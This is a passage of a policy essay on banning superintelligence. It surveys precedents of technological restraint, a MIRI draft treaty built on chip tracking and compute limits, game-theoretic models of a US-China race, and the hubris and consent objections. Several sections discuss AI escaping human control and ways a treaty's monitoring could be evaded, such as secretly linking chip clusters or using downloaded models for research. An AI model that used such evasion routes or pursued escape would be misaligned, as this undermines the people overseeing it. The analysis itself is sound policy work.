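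The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, asked for much more. According to Hughes, it wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnological research until scientists had investigated every safety issue and somebody had dealt with the social effects. No government agreed, and companies put nanoparticles into sunscreens, coatings and electronics. The narrower limit that Kurzweil preferred, on self-copying machines, has held so far without needing much restraint from anyone.

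The closest match to what Joy had in mind is the case of mirror-image bacteria. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror-image bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They advised against creating one, though some of them had been working towards it. Participants at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 discussed which related research could continue. Like Joy, the scientists were worried about a technology that could copy itself, and they acted before it existed. But they had no product to give up, thought success was at least ten years away, and could keep making mirror-image molecules for drugs.

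### Technologies worth a great deal of money

Superintelligence differs from all these cases because companies expect it to make them enormously rich. The research group AI Impacts has looked for precedents in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which covers cases in which somebody could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others. The project excludes technologies that did not work or were not profitable.

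AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger. The most dramatic is geoengineering, which would cool the planet by, for example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. He estimated that this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost $1 billion to $10 billion. No country has done it, and opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most experiments. Many countries have restricted nuclear power, sometimes losing tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year as a result. Drug companies almost never run human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, although such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner.

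Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives a longer list of examples, including vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose.

These cases are evidence against the view that profitable technologies always get developed, but they are weaker evidence than the dollar figures suggest, because most of the benefits would have gone to the public. Pfizer would not have earned a trillion dollars by having its vaccine a month sooner, and no company could charge the world for a cooler climate. AI Impacts considers this doubt about who could capture the value the biggest reason to question its conclusions, and it expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily.

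These forms of restraint also allow exceptions. Italy stopped using nuclear power while France built dozens of reactors. AI Impacts notes that two power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a ban only as successful as the restrictions on nuclear power would not be enough.

Geoengineering also shows how suddenly this kind of restraint can weaken. Climate scientists had treated the subject as taboo since the 1970s. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had increased more than twentyfold. The taboo had depended on the opinions of a few prominent people. The field was still tiny, though, and nobody has deployed the technology.

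However, restraint can last longer than its original supporters expect, because a technology that nobody uses stops improving. Nuclear power was getting cheaper with every plant until about 1970. Once countries built fewer plants, engineers learned less and costs stayed high, which became another reason not to build. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* concludes that it is much easier to regulate against innovation than against the spread of something people already know how to make. This favours stopping early, but it is less encouraging in 2026, when much of what companies need to build more capable AI is already in use.

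### The cases side by side

| Case | How valuable it looked | Who could build it | How visible the work was | Substitutes | Whether restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Moderate, with unpredictable effects | Many states | Poorly, because civilian laboratories look similar | Nuclear and conventional weapons | In the United States since 1969. The Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |
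| Atomic bombs (Baruch Plan) | Decisive | One state in 1946, several within 20 years | Tests were obvious, early research was not | None | It never began |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Any state with a chemical industry | Use is fairly visible, production is not | Conventional weapons | Mostly, since 1925 for use in war and since the 1990s for possession |
| Recombinant DNA | High for science, uncertain for business | A small number of laboratories | Well, among scientists who publish | Few | Yes, for less than a year, as planned |
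| Reproductive cloning | Low | Many laboratories, with difficulty | Poorly until a birth | Other fertility treatments | Apparently, for 29 years |
| Heritable genome editing | Low so far, possibly very high later | Many laboratories | Poorly until a birth | Screening embryos | Broken in 2018, and apparently held since |
| All nanotechnology (ETC Group) | High | Thousands of laboratories and companies | Mixed | Few | It never began |
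| Mirror-image bacteria | Low | Nobody yet | Fairly well, while scientists publish | Mirror-image molecules | Yes, for two years |
| Nuclear power | High | Industrial countries | Very well | Coal, gas and renewables | In some countries for decades, never worldwide |

Where restraint held, either the technology did not look very valuable at the time or people had a tolerable substitute. The two proposals that never began both concerned valuable technologies that had no good substitute. The ease of detecting violations seems to matter less than one might expect, since cloning has stayed rare although a clinic could probably hide an attempt for months. It probably matters more when the temptation is strong.

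Scharre and Lamberth reached a similar view from a larger set of cases. In their account, arms control depends on whether it is feasible and whether states want it, which is mostly a matter of how useful a weapon is compared with how horrible it seems. Their summary lists 44 attempts, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and rates only six as outright failures. The record is weaker than that count suggests, because the successes include keeping weapons off the Moon and the seabed, where few military leaders wanted to put them. They also stress that most military competition never leads to an agreement.

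Scharre and Lamberth found that a clear, complete ban usually works better than a rule about when people may use something. "No gas", for example, worked better than attempts to limit submarines to certain targets. A ban on lasers meant to blind people permanently has held since 1995, and they think it helped that the ban addresses the weapon's purpose, since technical details go out of date. This counts slightly against the American bill's threshold of 10^25 operations and gives some support to Sobel's definition, which is about defeating human control. Scharre and Lamberth were writing about military AI, however, and thought "no AI" could never be as clear a rule as "no gas".

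### What the lists leave out

It is hard to say how common restraint is, because people forget technologies that nobody built. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the researcher Matthijs Maas that begins with Joy's question, describes several abandoned projects, including the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima and American work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Governments also considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas argues that people remember failures of arms control better than abandoned projects. People also tend to decide afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, so they overlook the restraint.

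This bias is real, and it leads people to underestimate restraint. But the people who compile these lists are looking for restraint, which biases them toward overestimating it. Maas's examples of delay include electric cars, and he says they lost out to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. The poor batteries of the time seem a much better explanation. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis.

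Even 160 genuine cases would not show how often people exercise restraint, because nobody has counted the tempting technologies that people went ahead and built. Restraint would be fairly common if there were 200 of those, but rare if there were 20,000.

Secrecy biases the record too. A table drawn up in 1985 would probably have listed the convention as a success and the Soviet Union as a doubtful case at worst. Some of today's successes may look different if a defector reveals a secret program. Many cases are also unfinished. Restraint on mirror-image bacteria has held for two years, which is very little evidence about the next twenty.

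Maas did not think past cases gave much hope of restraining AI. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop without yielding profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged that AI had these features weakly or not at all. Public dislike of AI has grown since then, at least in the United States. The other two conditions have not become more favorable to restraint, since several companies compete and each new model earns money.

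### What would change each side's mind

There is no known example of rivals who all believed that a technology would bring a quick and overwhelming advantage, could all have built it, and permanently refrained. Barnett and colleagues' thesis is about this kind of technology, so cloning and biological weapons are not counterexamples to it. The treaties on missiles and missile defence come closest. They should persuade a sceptic that rivals can forgo something useful for about 30 years if there are only two of them and each can see what the other is doing. A pause of that length would give safety research a long time, though it would not be permanent.

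Embryo editing might one day provide a harder test. If doctors could reliably give children much better health or higher intelligence, and most countries still refused for a generation even though their neighbours could go ahead, it would be hard to argue that competition always stops countries from giving up a useful technology. Barnett and colleagues could still set the case aside, as they did cloning, because the advantage would come slowly. To meet that objection, countries would have to give up a technology that brought an advantage within a few years, and the obvious candidate is AI.

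The best-known failures of restraint give people who favour a ban less reason to reconsider than their critics think, because they happened under poor conditions. The Baruch Plan failed before anyone had agreed to it, and the Soviet Union cheated on a treaty that had no inspections. Stronger evidence against a ban would be a failure where few parties could build the technology, outsiders could monitor the work, and the parties agreed on the danger. North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, is a partial example. The case for a ban would be considerably weaker if several more countries did the same while under inspection, or if a laboratory made a mirror-image bacterium soon after its field had agreed not to.

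Grace argues that refusing to build an AI likely to destroy its makers takes no more self-denial than refusing to build any other useless machine, which would let supporters of relinquishment set the precedents aside. But makers who expect to stay in control would not see the AI as useless, so for them the Baruch Plan is still the relevant precedent.

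## Whether a ban on superintelligence could be enforced

Rival governments would keep a ban on superintelligence only if each could check on the others. In 2000, Joy thought such checks would be difficult but possible. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. This was an odd model because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, although governments were then negotiating a protocol to add them. Under his plan, companies would have to open their work to outsiders, presumably in return for new protection of their trade secrets. Scientists would follow a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations "even at high personal cost". He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

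### Chips instead of "knowledge alone"

Joy expected the dangerous technologies to need no large facilities or rare materials, so his inspectors would have had an enormous job. The most capable AI models have so far needed both large facilities and rare materials. Companies train them on thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that need their own electrical substations and give off heat that satellites can detect.

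Few companies can make AI chips. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, described the supply chain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from November 2025. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors inside them. TSMC depends on printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. China has the beginnings of its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

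Inspectors could therefore monitor chips much as they monitor uranium, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or run an ordinary chatbot, so finding them does not show what their owner is doing. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year.

### A draft treaty, step by step

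The MIRI draft is the most detailed public plan for a ban, and a shorter version appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. It starts by counting chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners could keep using their chips but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them. Monitors would also track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

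The draft then limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | More than two years |

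These limits fit together well for a single legal, undeclared cluster, which would need two years to reach the banned level. But someone who secretly linked 100 such clusters, worth about $50 million in total, could reach it in about a week. The draft therefore also bans research on training methods that work across scattered sites.

Inspectors would next have to work out what the declared chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent training but still let them run a chatbot. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they were still unsure, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Chips that reported their own use would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take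 two to five years to make them secure against a government trying to cheat.

The United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council, each with a veto. This is realistic, but it creates a serious weakness. Either country could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours, but the council would have to agree unanimously. As the draft stands, each could therefore block inspections on its own territory, a protection the Soviet Union also had under the Biological Weapons Convention. Both governments could still use spies and satellites, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers, which Joy did not propose for the scientists he wanted to speak out.

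The research rules would forbid work that makes general AI systems much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish such work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. But they count about 70,000 people at the main AI conferences, and admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

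A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could call for sanctions or make the country give up chips. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb the facilities, whether or not their owner had joined the treaty, and the other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. The treaty would cover non-members because Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China halted, someone else would catch up in just a couple of years.

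Each of the treaty's two founders is a nuclear power and seems unlikely to promise not to retaliate for an airstrike on its own territory. The threat of a strike is much more credible against a small country, so the founders would comply mainly out of self-interest.

### Banning something that does not exist

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Like Sobel's definition in Britain, this describes what people fear, but nobody could safely test whether an AI meets it. They would therefore treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so that inspectors can count operations instead of judging a machine's abilities.

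This makes the rule enforceable, but which models it bans now depends entirely on the number chosen. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so any limit will ban some harmless models and might permit a dangerous one. The draft's ceiling of 10^24 is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, and by mid-2025 companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that ceiling. The drafters deliberately set it low because they would rather ban too much than too little.

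A more basic problem is that governments may not mean the same thing by "superintelligence" as campaigners do. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". The Chinese version of the agreement refers to "AI" throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. His remark at the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins may therefore have been about AI as a whole. A treaty could define its terms, but the two governments have not yet shown that they are discussing the technology campaigners want to ban.

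### Training gets cheaper

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in about a week without telling anybody or breaking the treaty, so the treaty would no longer prevent what it was meant to prevent.

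Inspectors could respond by lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. The alternative is to slow the research. If the computing needed fell by a factor of 1.5 each year instead of three, the same change would take about 11 years, and at a factor of 1.2 it would take about 25. Since the drafters want a halt that could last for decades, the treaty depends on the research ban at least as much as on counting chips. Sudden jumps in efficiency are another danger. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by about a factor of seven on its own.

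### Models that people already have

A ban cannot recall models whose weights developers have already published. The best of these trail the best closed models by only months, so if a ban began tomorrow, anyone with enough chips could still run something close to the best models on sale. The draft acknowledges this and tries only to stop people from improving old models, by banning further training above 10^23 operations.

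That was a reasonable compromise in 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence just by running. The judgement looks doubtful in late 2026, since METR attributes most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research and development. The drafters anticipated this problem, writing that if a model can substantially automate AI development, inspectors have to control how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones, which is much more invasive. Dangerous use would also be hard to spot, because a request to make code run faster looks much the same whether the code trains a superintelligence or sorts a company's invoices.

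The research ban has a related weakness because it assumes that few enough people can do the work for officials to interview them and track their jobs. Officials could not do this with copies of a downloaded model that did the research. Those copies would still need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas, so a limit on hardware would slow them down. But a ban that began now would need more surveillance than one that began in 2025, and one that began in 2028 would probably need more still.

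### Why a government might want to keep the ban

Inspections matter less if neither side wants to cheat. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. Dominating the other is worth 10 to a government, and being dominated is worth 0. An equal race gives each an even chance of dominating or being dominated, so it is worth 5. If both hold back, life continues much as now, which is worth 6.

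| No danger of catastrophe | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| United States races | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

This is the same prisoner's dilemma that the companies face, so both countries race and get 5 when they could have had 6.

Now suppose both governments believe that if either of them races, there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −20 to everyone. A country that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

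| 20 per cent risk of shared catastrophe | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | −4, 4 |
| United States races | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too (6 instead of 4). Mutual restraint has become stable, because neither country gains by breaking it alone. But a mutual race is also stable, since a country that expects its rival to race gets 0 by racing and −4 by holding back. Each government does better by holding back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will. If both put the risk at 40 per cent, 27 per cent confidence is enough, so governments that fear the technology more can hold back with less trust in each other.

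Good inspections can also deter cheating. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, racing alone is worth 7, so a government would be tempted to cheat. If its rival catches it in time and both then race, it gets only 2.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time is above about 22 per cent. With no fear of catastrophe, that chance would have to be above 80 per cent. Inspectors therefore do not need to be perfect, provided both governments are at least somewhat afraid of catastrophe.

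### Formal models of the race

These payoffs are invented, but Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They assumed that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make mutual restraint stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Once it is about nine times as bad, a country should hold back even if its rival races. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

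The result changes if one country is ahead. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the same formulas imply that the leader should hold back whatever the follower does, but that the follower should race. The follower has more to gain from taking risks, so persuading only the leader to hold back is not enough. The model also assumes that a pause removes all the danger and lets the pausing country build superintelligence safely later, so it describes a successful delay and gives little support to a permanent ban.

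Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that once a race is under way, a catastrophe that would hit everybody equally cannot deter anyone from racing, because the loss is the same whichever option they choose. He expects that even serious accidents would not stop the race as long as the winner would still take everything. To change the incentives, he proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and having the winner share the prize.

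The right-hand column of the second table already shows Tan's effect. If China is going to race anyway, the United States does better by 4 if it joins in. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, both American payoffs would fall by 36, but the difference between them would still be 4. Tan is right about a government that is certain its rival will not stop, but only on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If two racers cut corners and the risk doubled to 40 per cent, joining the race would be worth −5 and staying out −4, so the United States would do better to hold back even if China raced.

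Rivals can also change their plans. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The chance of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing flat out is no longer an equilibrium, even though the firms care only about their own profits. In between, the firms may race or hold back. Restraint becomes harder when firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that cheats can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. This gives some formal support to Joy's demand that companies be open about their work. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

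The models therefore differ mainly in their factual assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh's model applies to rivals who can see each other and still have time to stop, while Tan's applies to rivals who are sure that the other will never stop.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Scher and colleagues wrote their plan, they judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development, but the two have since begun to talk. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that officials from both countries held a first dialogue on AI just before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The summit then produced the agreement on regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue had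 begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

The MIRI draft's possible path to a full treaty starts with joint declarations and secure communication channels, and the two governments now have some of both. It continues with lists of data centres, advance notice of large training runs and joint tests of inspection methods, and only then reaches a ban. Neither government has announced any of these later steps. Even a government that fully intended to race would want a hotline, because it helps prevent an accident from turning into a war.

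### The price in privacy and power

The amount of surveillance a ban needs depends on how small a dangerous project can be. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argued that if individuals could cause mass destruction, civilisation would need extremely effective policing to stop them in advance. He imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software watches for suspicious behaviour. If the danger came from powerful states, he argued, civilisation would instead need much stronger global governance. He acknowledged that constant surveillance could also help despots protect themselves from rebellion.

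As long as superintelligence requires large data centres, a ban needs cooperation between governments but little surveillance of ordinary people. If home computers became sufficient for training, a ban would need something closer to Bostrom's tags. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers is "certainly not morally desirable", and this is a large part of their case for restricting research. They would limit what thousands of researchers may study and publish so that nobody has to monitor billions of people's computers.

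That trade is defensible, but it is the censorship that Dyson objected to. The drafters suggest that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They cite as precedent a 1946 American law that makes information about designing nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Nuclear weapon design is also a much narrower subject than making software learn more efficiently.

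The concentration of power is a separate worry. People can flee a bad national government, and its rivals can oppose it, but nobody could flee an abusive world authority. The draft would leave two governments in charge, which protects each from the other but protects everyone else much less. They would decide which research is legal everywhere, and could attack countries that had no vote on the rules. Inspectors might also steal commercial secrets, or a government might use a suspected data centre as a pretext for a strike it already wanted. The draft requires the council to review every such attack, but either member could veto a finding against itself.

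Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because whoever built a superintelligence that obeyed them, possibly a group of ten people or fewer, might gain unrivalled power. But they also think nobody knows how to build one that obeys, so they consider extinction the more likely result of carrying on. On their view, tyranny is mainly a worry for people who are more optimistic about control. Those people have reason to fear both a ban run by two governments and a superintelligence run by one company, and it is not obvious which is worse.

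Enforcing a ban by force could also start a war, but so could an AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so any ban would have to cover its factories, but China does not recognise its government. The drafters suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

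### What would settle the matter

Governments could test much of this before signing an agreement. Officials in a willing country could hide clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips and ask foreign inspectors to find them. Finding even one in four in time would be enough to deter cheating in the example with a 10 per cent risk. An American company and a Chinese one could each let the other country's experts try to detect a training run disguised as ordinary use.

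The most important thing to measure is how fast AI methods would improve if researchers had far fewer chips. Much of the progress may come from experiments on large clusters. If so, limiting hardware would also slow research, and governments could keep the research ban narrow. But if a small group with 16 chips and a downloaded model could keep cutting the computing needed for training by a factor of three each year, the draft's limits would remain effective for only about four years, even if everyone complied. Companies could begin to test this by giving some teams a small, fixed amount of computing and comparing their discoveries with those of teams that have plenty.

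The behaviour of American and Chinese leaders would give some evidence of whether they believe in the danger of superintelligence, though no experiment can show it. The two countries could exchange lists of their largest data centres, which would reveal little because their intelligence agencies probably know the locations already. If they refused even that, it would be hard to imagine either letting the other's inspectors inside.

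## Whether the case rests on hubris or on risk

Inspectors could tell a government whether its rivals were complying with a ban on superintelligence, but when to lift the ban would depend on why people wanted it. Removing the danger would answer an objection based on risk but not one based on hubris.

The risk and hubris objections differ in whether they would still stand if somebody proved the technology safe. Suppose that in 2040 every competent expert agrees that a new superintelligence will obey the people in charge of it and will not kill anyone or escape. Anyone who objected only because of risk would then let it go ahead, so anyone who still says no has another objection.

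The test works only if "safe" has a fairly narrow meaning. Here it means that the technology is no more likely to kill people or escape their control than the machines they already live with. If it meant free of every bad consequence, almost any objection would count as a safety concern, including the worry that God disapproves. The test shows only what an objection depends on, not whether it is correct, and one person can hold several objections at once.

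### Overstepping and overconfidence

People use the word "hubris" for both overstepping, which is doing something that is not for human beings to do, however well they do it, and overconfidence, which is overestimating one's ability. A man who takes the controls of an airliner after one flying lesson is overconfident, but flying airliners is not wrong in itself. A scientist who creates a new kind of mind might do it perfectly and still, in some people's eyes, overstep by taking a role that belongs to God or nature.

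Engineers' overconfidence is evidence that a technology is riskier than they calculate. Suppose they calculate that a machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, but such calculations are badly wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent when the calculation is wrong, the total risk is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.11 per cent. That is 11 times the engineers' figure, and about 90 per cent of it comes from the possibility that they have made a mistake. Someone who thinks engineers are overconfident in this way should raise her estimate of the risk, and lower it again if they build up a good record.

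Overconfidence can make disaster more likely, so a charge of overconfidence belongs with the risk objection. The hubris objection is a charge of overstepping, which does not depend on the level of risk. If creating a mind is wrong in itself, it is just as wrong at a risk of zero as at 50 per cent.

Engineers who overrate themselves may fail to build the dangerous machine, so overconfidence does not always make disaster more likely. This is roughly what happened with the assemblers Joy warned about. The charge of hubris matters most where making something powerful is easier than making it reliable. AI seems to be like that, since companies train powerful systems whose workings they do not understand.

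### Joy's passages on humility

Joy wrote about humility several times, and most of these passages turn out to be about overconfidence.

Joy's grandmother, a nurse, strongly opposed the overuse of antibiotics. She was not against medicine, since better treatments had greatly helped her diabetic husband. Joy wrote that she was aware of "the order of life" and of the need to respect it. He defended her attitude by saying that such common sense is "often right, in advance of the scientific evidence", and earlier in the essay he had described how the overuse of antibiotics produced resistant and more dangerous bacteria. On this account, respect for the order of life is useful because it predicts harm, even though the phrase sounds like a boundary that people must not cross. This is an argument about risk, although one good prediction about antibiotics is weak support for a rule about robots.

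Joy also thought she would find it "greatly arrogant" to design a robotic "replacement species", given how much trouble people have making simple things work and understanding themselves. This is another objection to overconfidence. But if the engineers were as good as they thought, and their robots peacefully took humanity's place over two centuries while people had fewer and fewer children, Joy would surely still object, because he feared extinction. The definition of "safe" above misses this case, since the robots need not kill or disobey anybody. Anyone applying the test here should therefore count a successful replacement as a disaster.

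The passage on uploading, which means moving a person's mind into a machine, is harder to classify. Joy doubted that people who had done this would still be themselves, or even human, and wrote that "our humanity may well be lost". In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, More rightly called such comments "frustratingly offhand". Joy might have meant that the person dies and a copy carries on, in which case uploading is lethal and he was objecting to a risk. Or he might have meant that the person survives but loses something valuable. Experiments could not show which had happened, because in either case the upload would remember the person's life and report that all had gone well. Toth-Fejel (2000), an engineer who had studied self-replicating machines, argued in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* that an atom-for-atom copy of a person would be just as human as a baby conceived by in vitro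 fertilisation (IVF). That may be so, but it does not show that the copy would be the same person, and a robot would not be an atom-for-atom copy.

Joy's remark that engineers overestimate their design abilities is purely about overconfidence, as is the lesson he drew from the atomic bomb. The physicists started work for fear that Hitler would get a bomb first, but they continued after Germany surrendered, and Joy thought the most likely reason was momentum. He quoted Freeman Dyson, who said that nuclear weapons gave scientists "an illusion of illimitable power" and called this technical arrogance. Dyson's point was that excitement spoils judgement, which would help explain why the physicists continued.

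Even in the most religious sentence of his essay, Joy's objection depends on risk. He wrote that scientific truth could be "a dangerous substitute for God if it is likely to lead to our extinction", whereas a believer would presumably object to a substitute for God even if it were safe.

A few passages pass the test. Joy quoted Thoreau's remark that people are rich in proportion to what they can afford to let alone. He also borrowed from the writer Jacques Attali the idea that a society might pursue fraternity instead of eternal life, and concluded that near immortality through robotics "may not be the most desirable utopia". He could think this even if the robotics were perfectly safe. But an opinion about how to live well gives Joy a reason to refuse immortality, and hardly a reason to forbid it to Kurzweil. He also worried that genetic engineering might divide people into several unequal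 species and so threaten the equality on which democracy rests. Because that worry concerns how people would treat one another, it might justify a law.

Joy's argument for relinquishment depends on his claim about extinction. It would be about as strong if he had left out the passage about his grandmother. If he had left out the danger of extinction, his essay would have offered only some sensible advice about wanting less and an argument for regulating genetic enhancement.

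### Consent and dignity

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting its proposed prohibition, safety and "strong public buy-in". If danger were the only problem, the second would be unnecessary, because scientists would already have dealt with the danger in meeting the first.

Anthony Aguirre gave the reason in Hardin's announcement, complaining that nobody developing these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK". A surgeon who operates on a patient without asking wrongs the patient even if the operation goes perfectly. The surgeon need not be overconfident, and surgery is a proper thing for humans to do, so the complaint is about consent rather than risk or hubris.

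The argument from consent gets much of its force from risk, however. Bell introduced the telephone without a public vote, and few people think he wronged anyone. Superintelligence is different because it might kill everyone or irreversibly change everyone's life. If it were safe, the case for asking everyone first would be much weaker. Some case would remain, because an irreversible change is a lot to impose on people even when it does them no harm.

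The case can also rest on dignity. In the kindest of Kaczynski's futures, an elite looks after everyone else as if they were domestic animals. If a superintelligence did this extremely well, nobody would be ill or poor, but no human being would decide anything important. Many people would hate this arrangement, although it would be perfectly safe, because they would no longer govern themselves. A colony with an efficient foreign governor has a similar complaint. The objection doesn't depend on the presumption of whoever built the machine, since people would hate the arrangement just as much if the caretaker had come from another planet. Mary Robinson, the former Irish president, seems to have had something like this in mind when she told the statement's organisers that pursuing superintelligence threatened "the very foundations of our common humanity".

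The grounds come apart if the test is repeated with more concessions each time.

| Ground | The technology is safe | It is safe, and nearly everyone agrees to it | It is safe, everyone agrees, and people still govern themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, including overconfidence | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |
| Consent | Stands, but weaker | Mostly lapses | Lapses |
| Dignity | Stands | Disputable, because people may freely choose a caretaker | Lapses |
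| Overstepping | Stands | Stands | Stands |

People with any of these views can sign the 2025 statement, because it does not commit them to lifting the ban once both conditions are met. The second condition, public support, also puts no limit on people's reasons. A voter who withholds support because she thinks superintelligence is blasphemous counts as much as one who does so after studying the safety research.

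Few of the signatories Hardin quotes argue that building superintelligence would overstep human limits. Mark Beall does use the word "hubris", saying that superintelligence "without proper safeguards" could be its ultimate expression. He was talking about recklessness, since superintelligence with proper safeguards would presumably not be hubris on his account.

### What a permanent ban must rest on

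The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence with no condition for lifting the ban. This doesn't show whether its sponsors think building superintelligence is wrong in itself or only too risky, because laws of both kinds often have no end date. A speed limit is there to reduce risk, and lawmakers can raise it when roads and cars improve. A law against buying votes is different, because nobody expects better methods to make buying votes acceptable. The question for the bill's sponsors is whether their ban is more like the speed limit or the law against buying votes.

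Sanders and Casar mostly argue that companies could lose control of AI and cause a catastrophe. That makes the ban more like a safety rule, which can be lifted if the risk falls. They need a further argument if they mean that no future Congress should ever repeal it.

The risk objection would be permanent if nobody ever learned to control a superintelligence, or to tell whether they had. Predicting that nobody ever will is a very strong claim about the whole future of science, and even Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that safe superintelligence is impossible.

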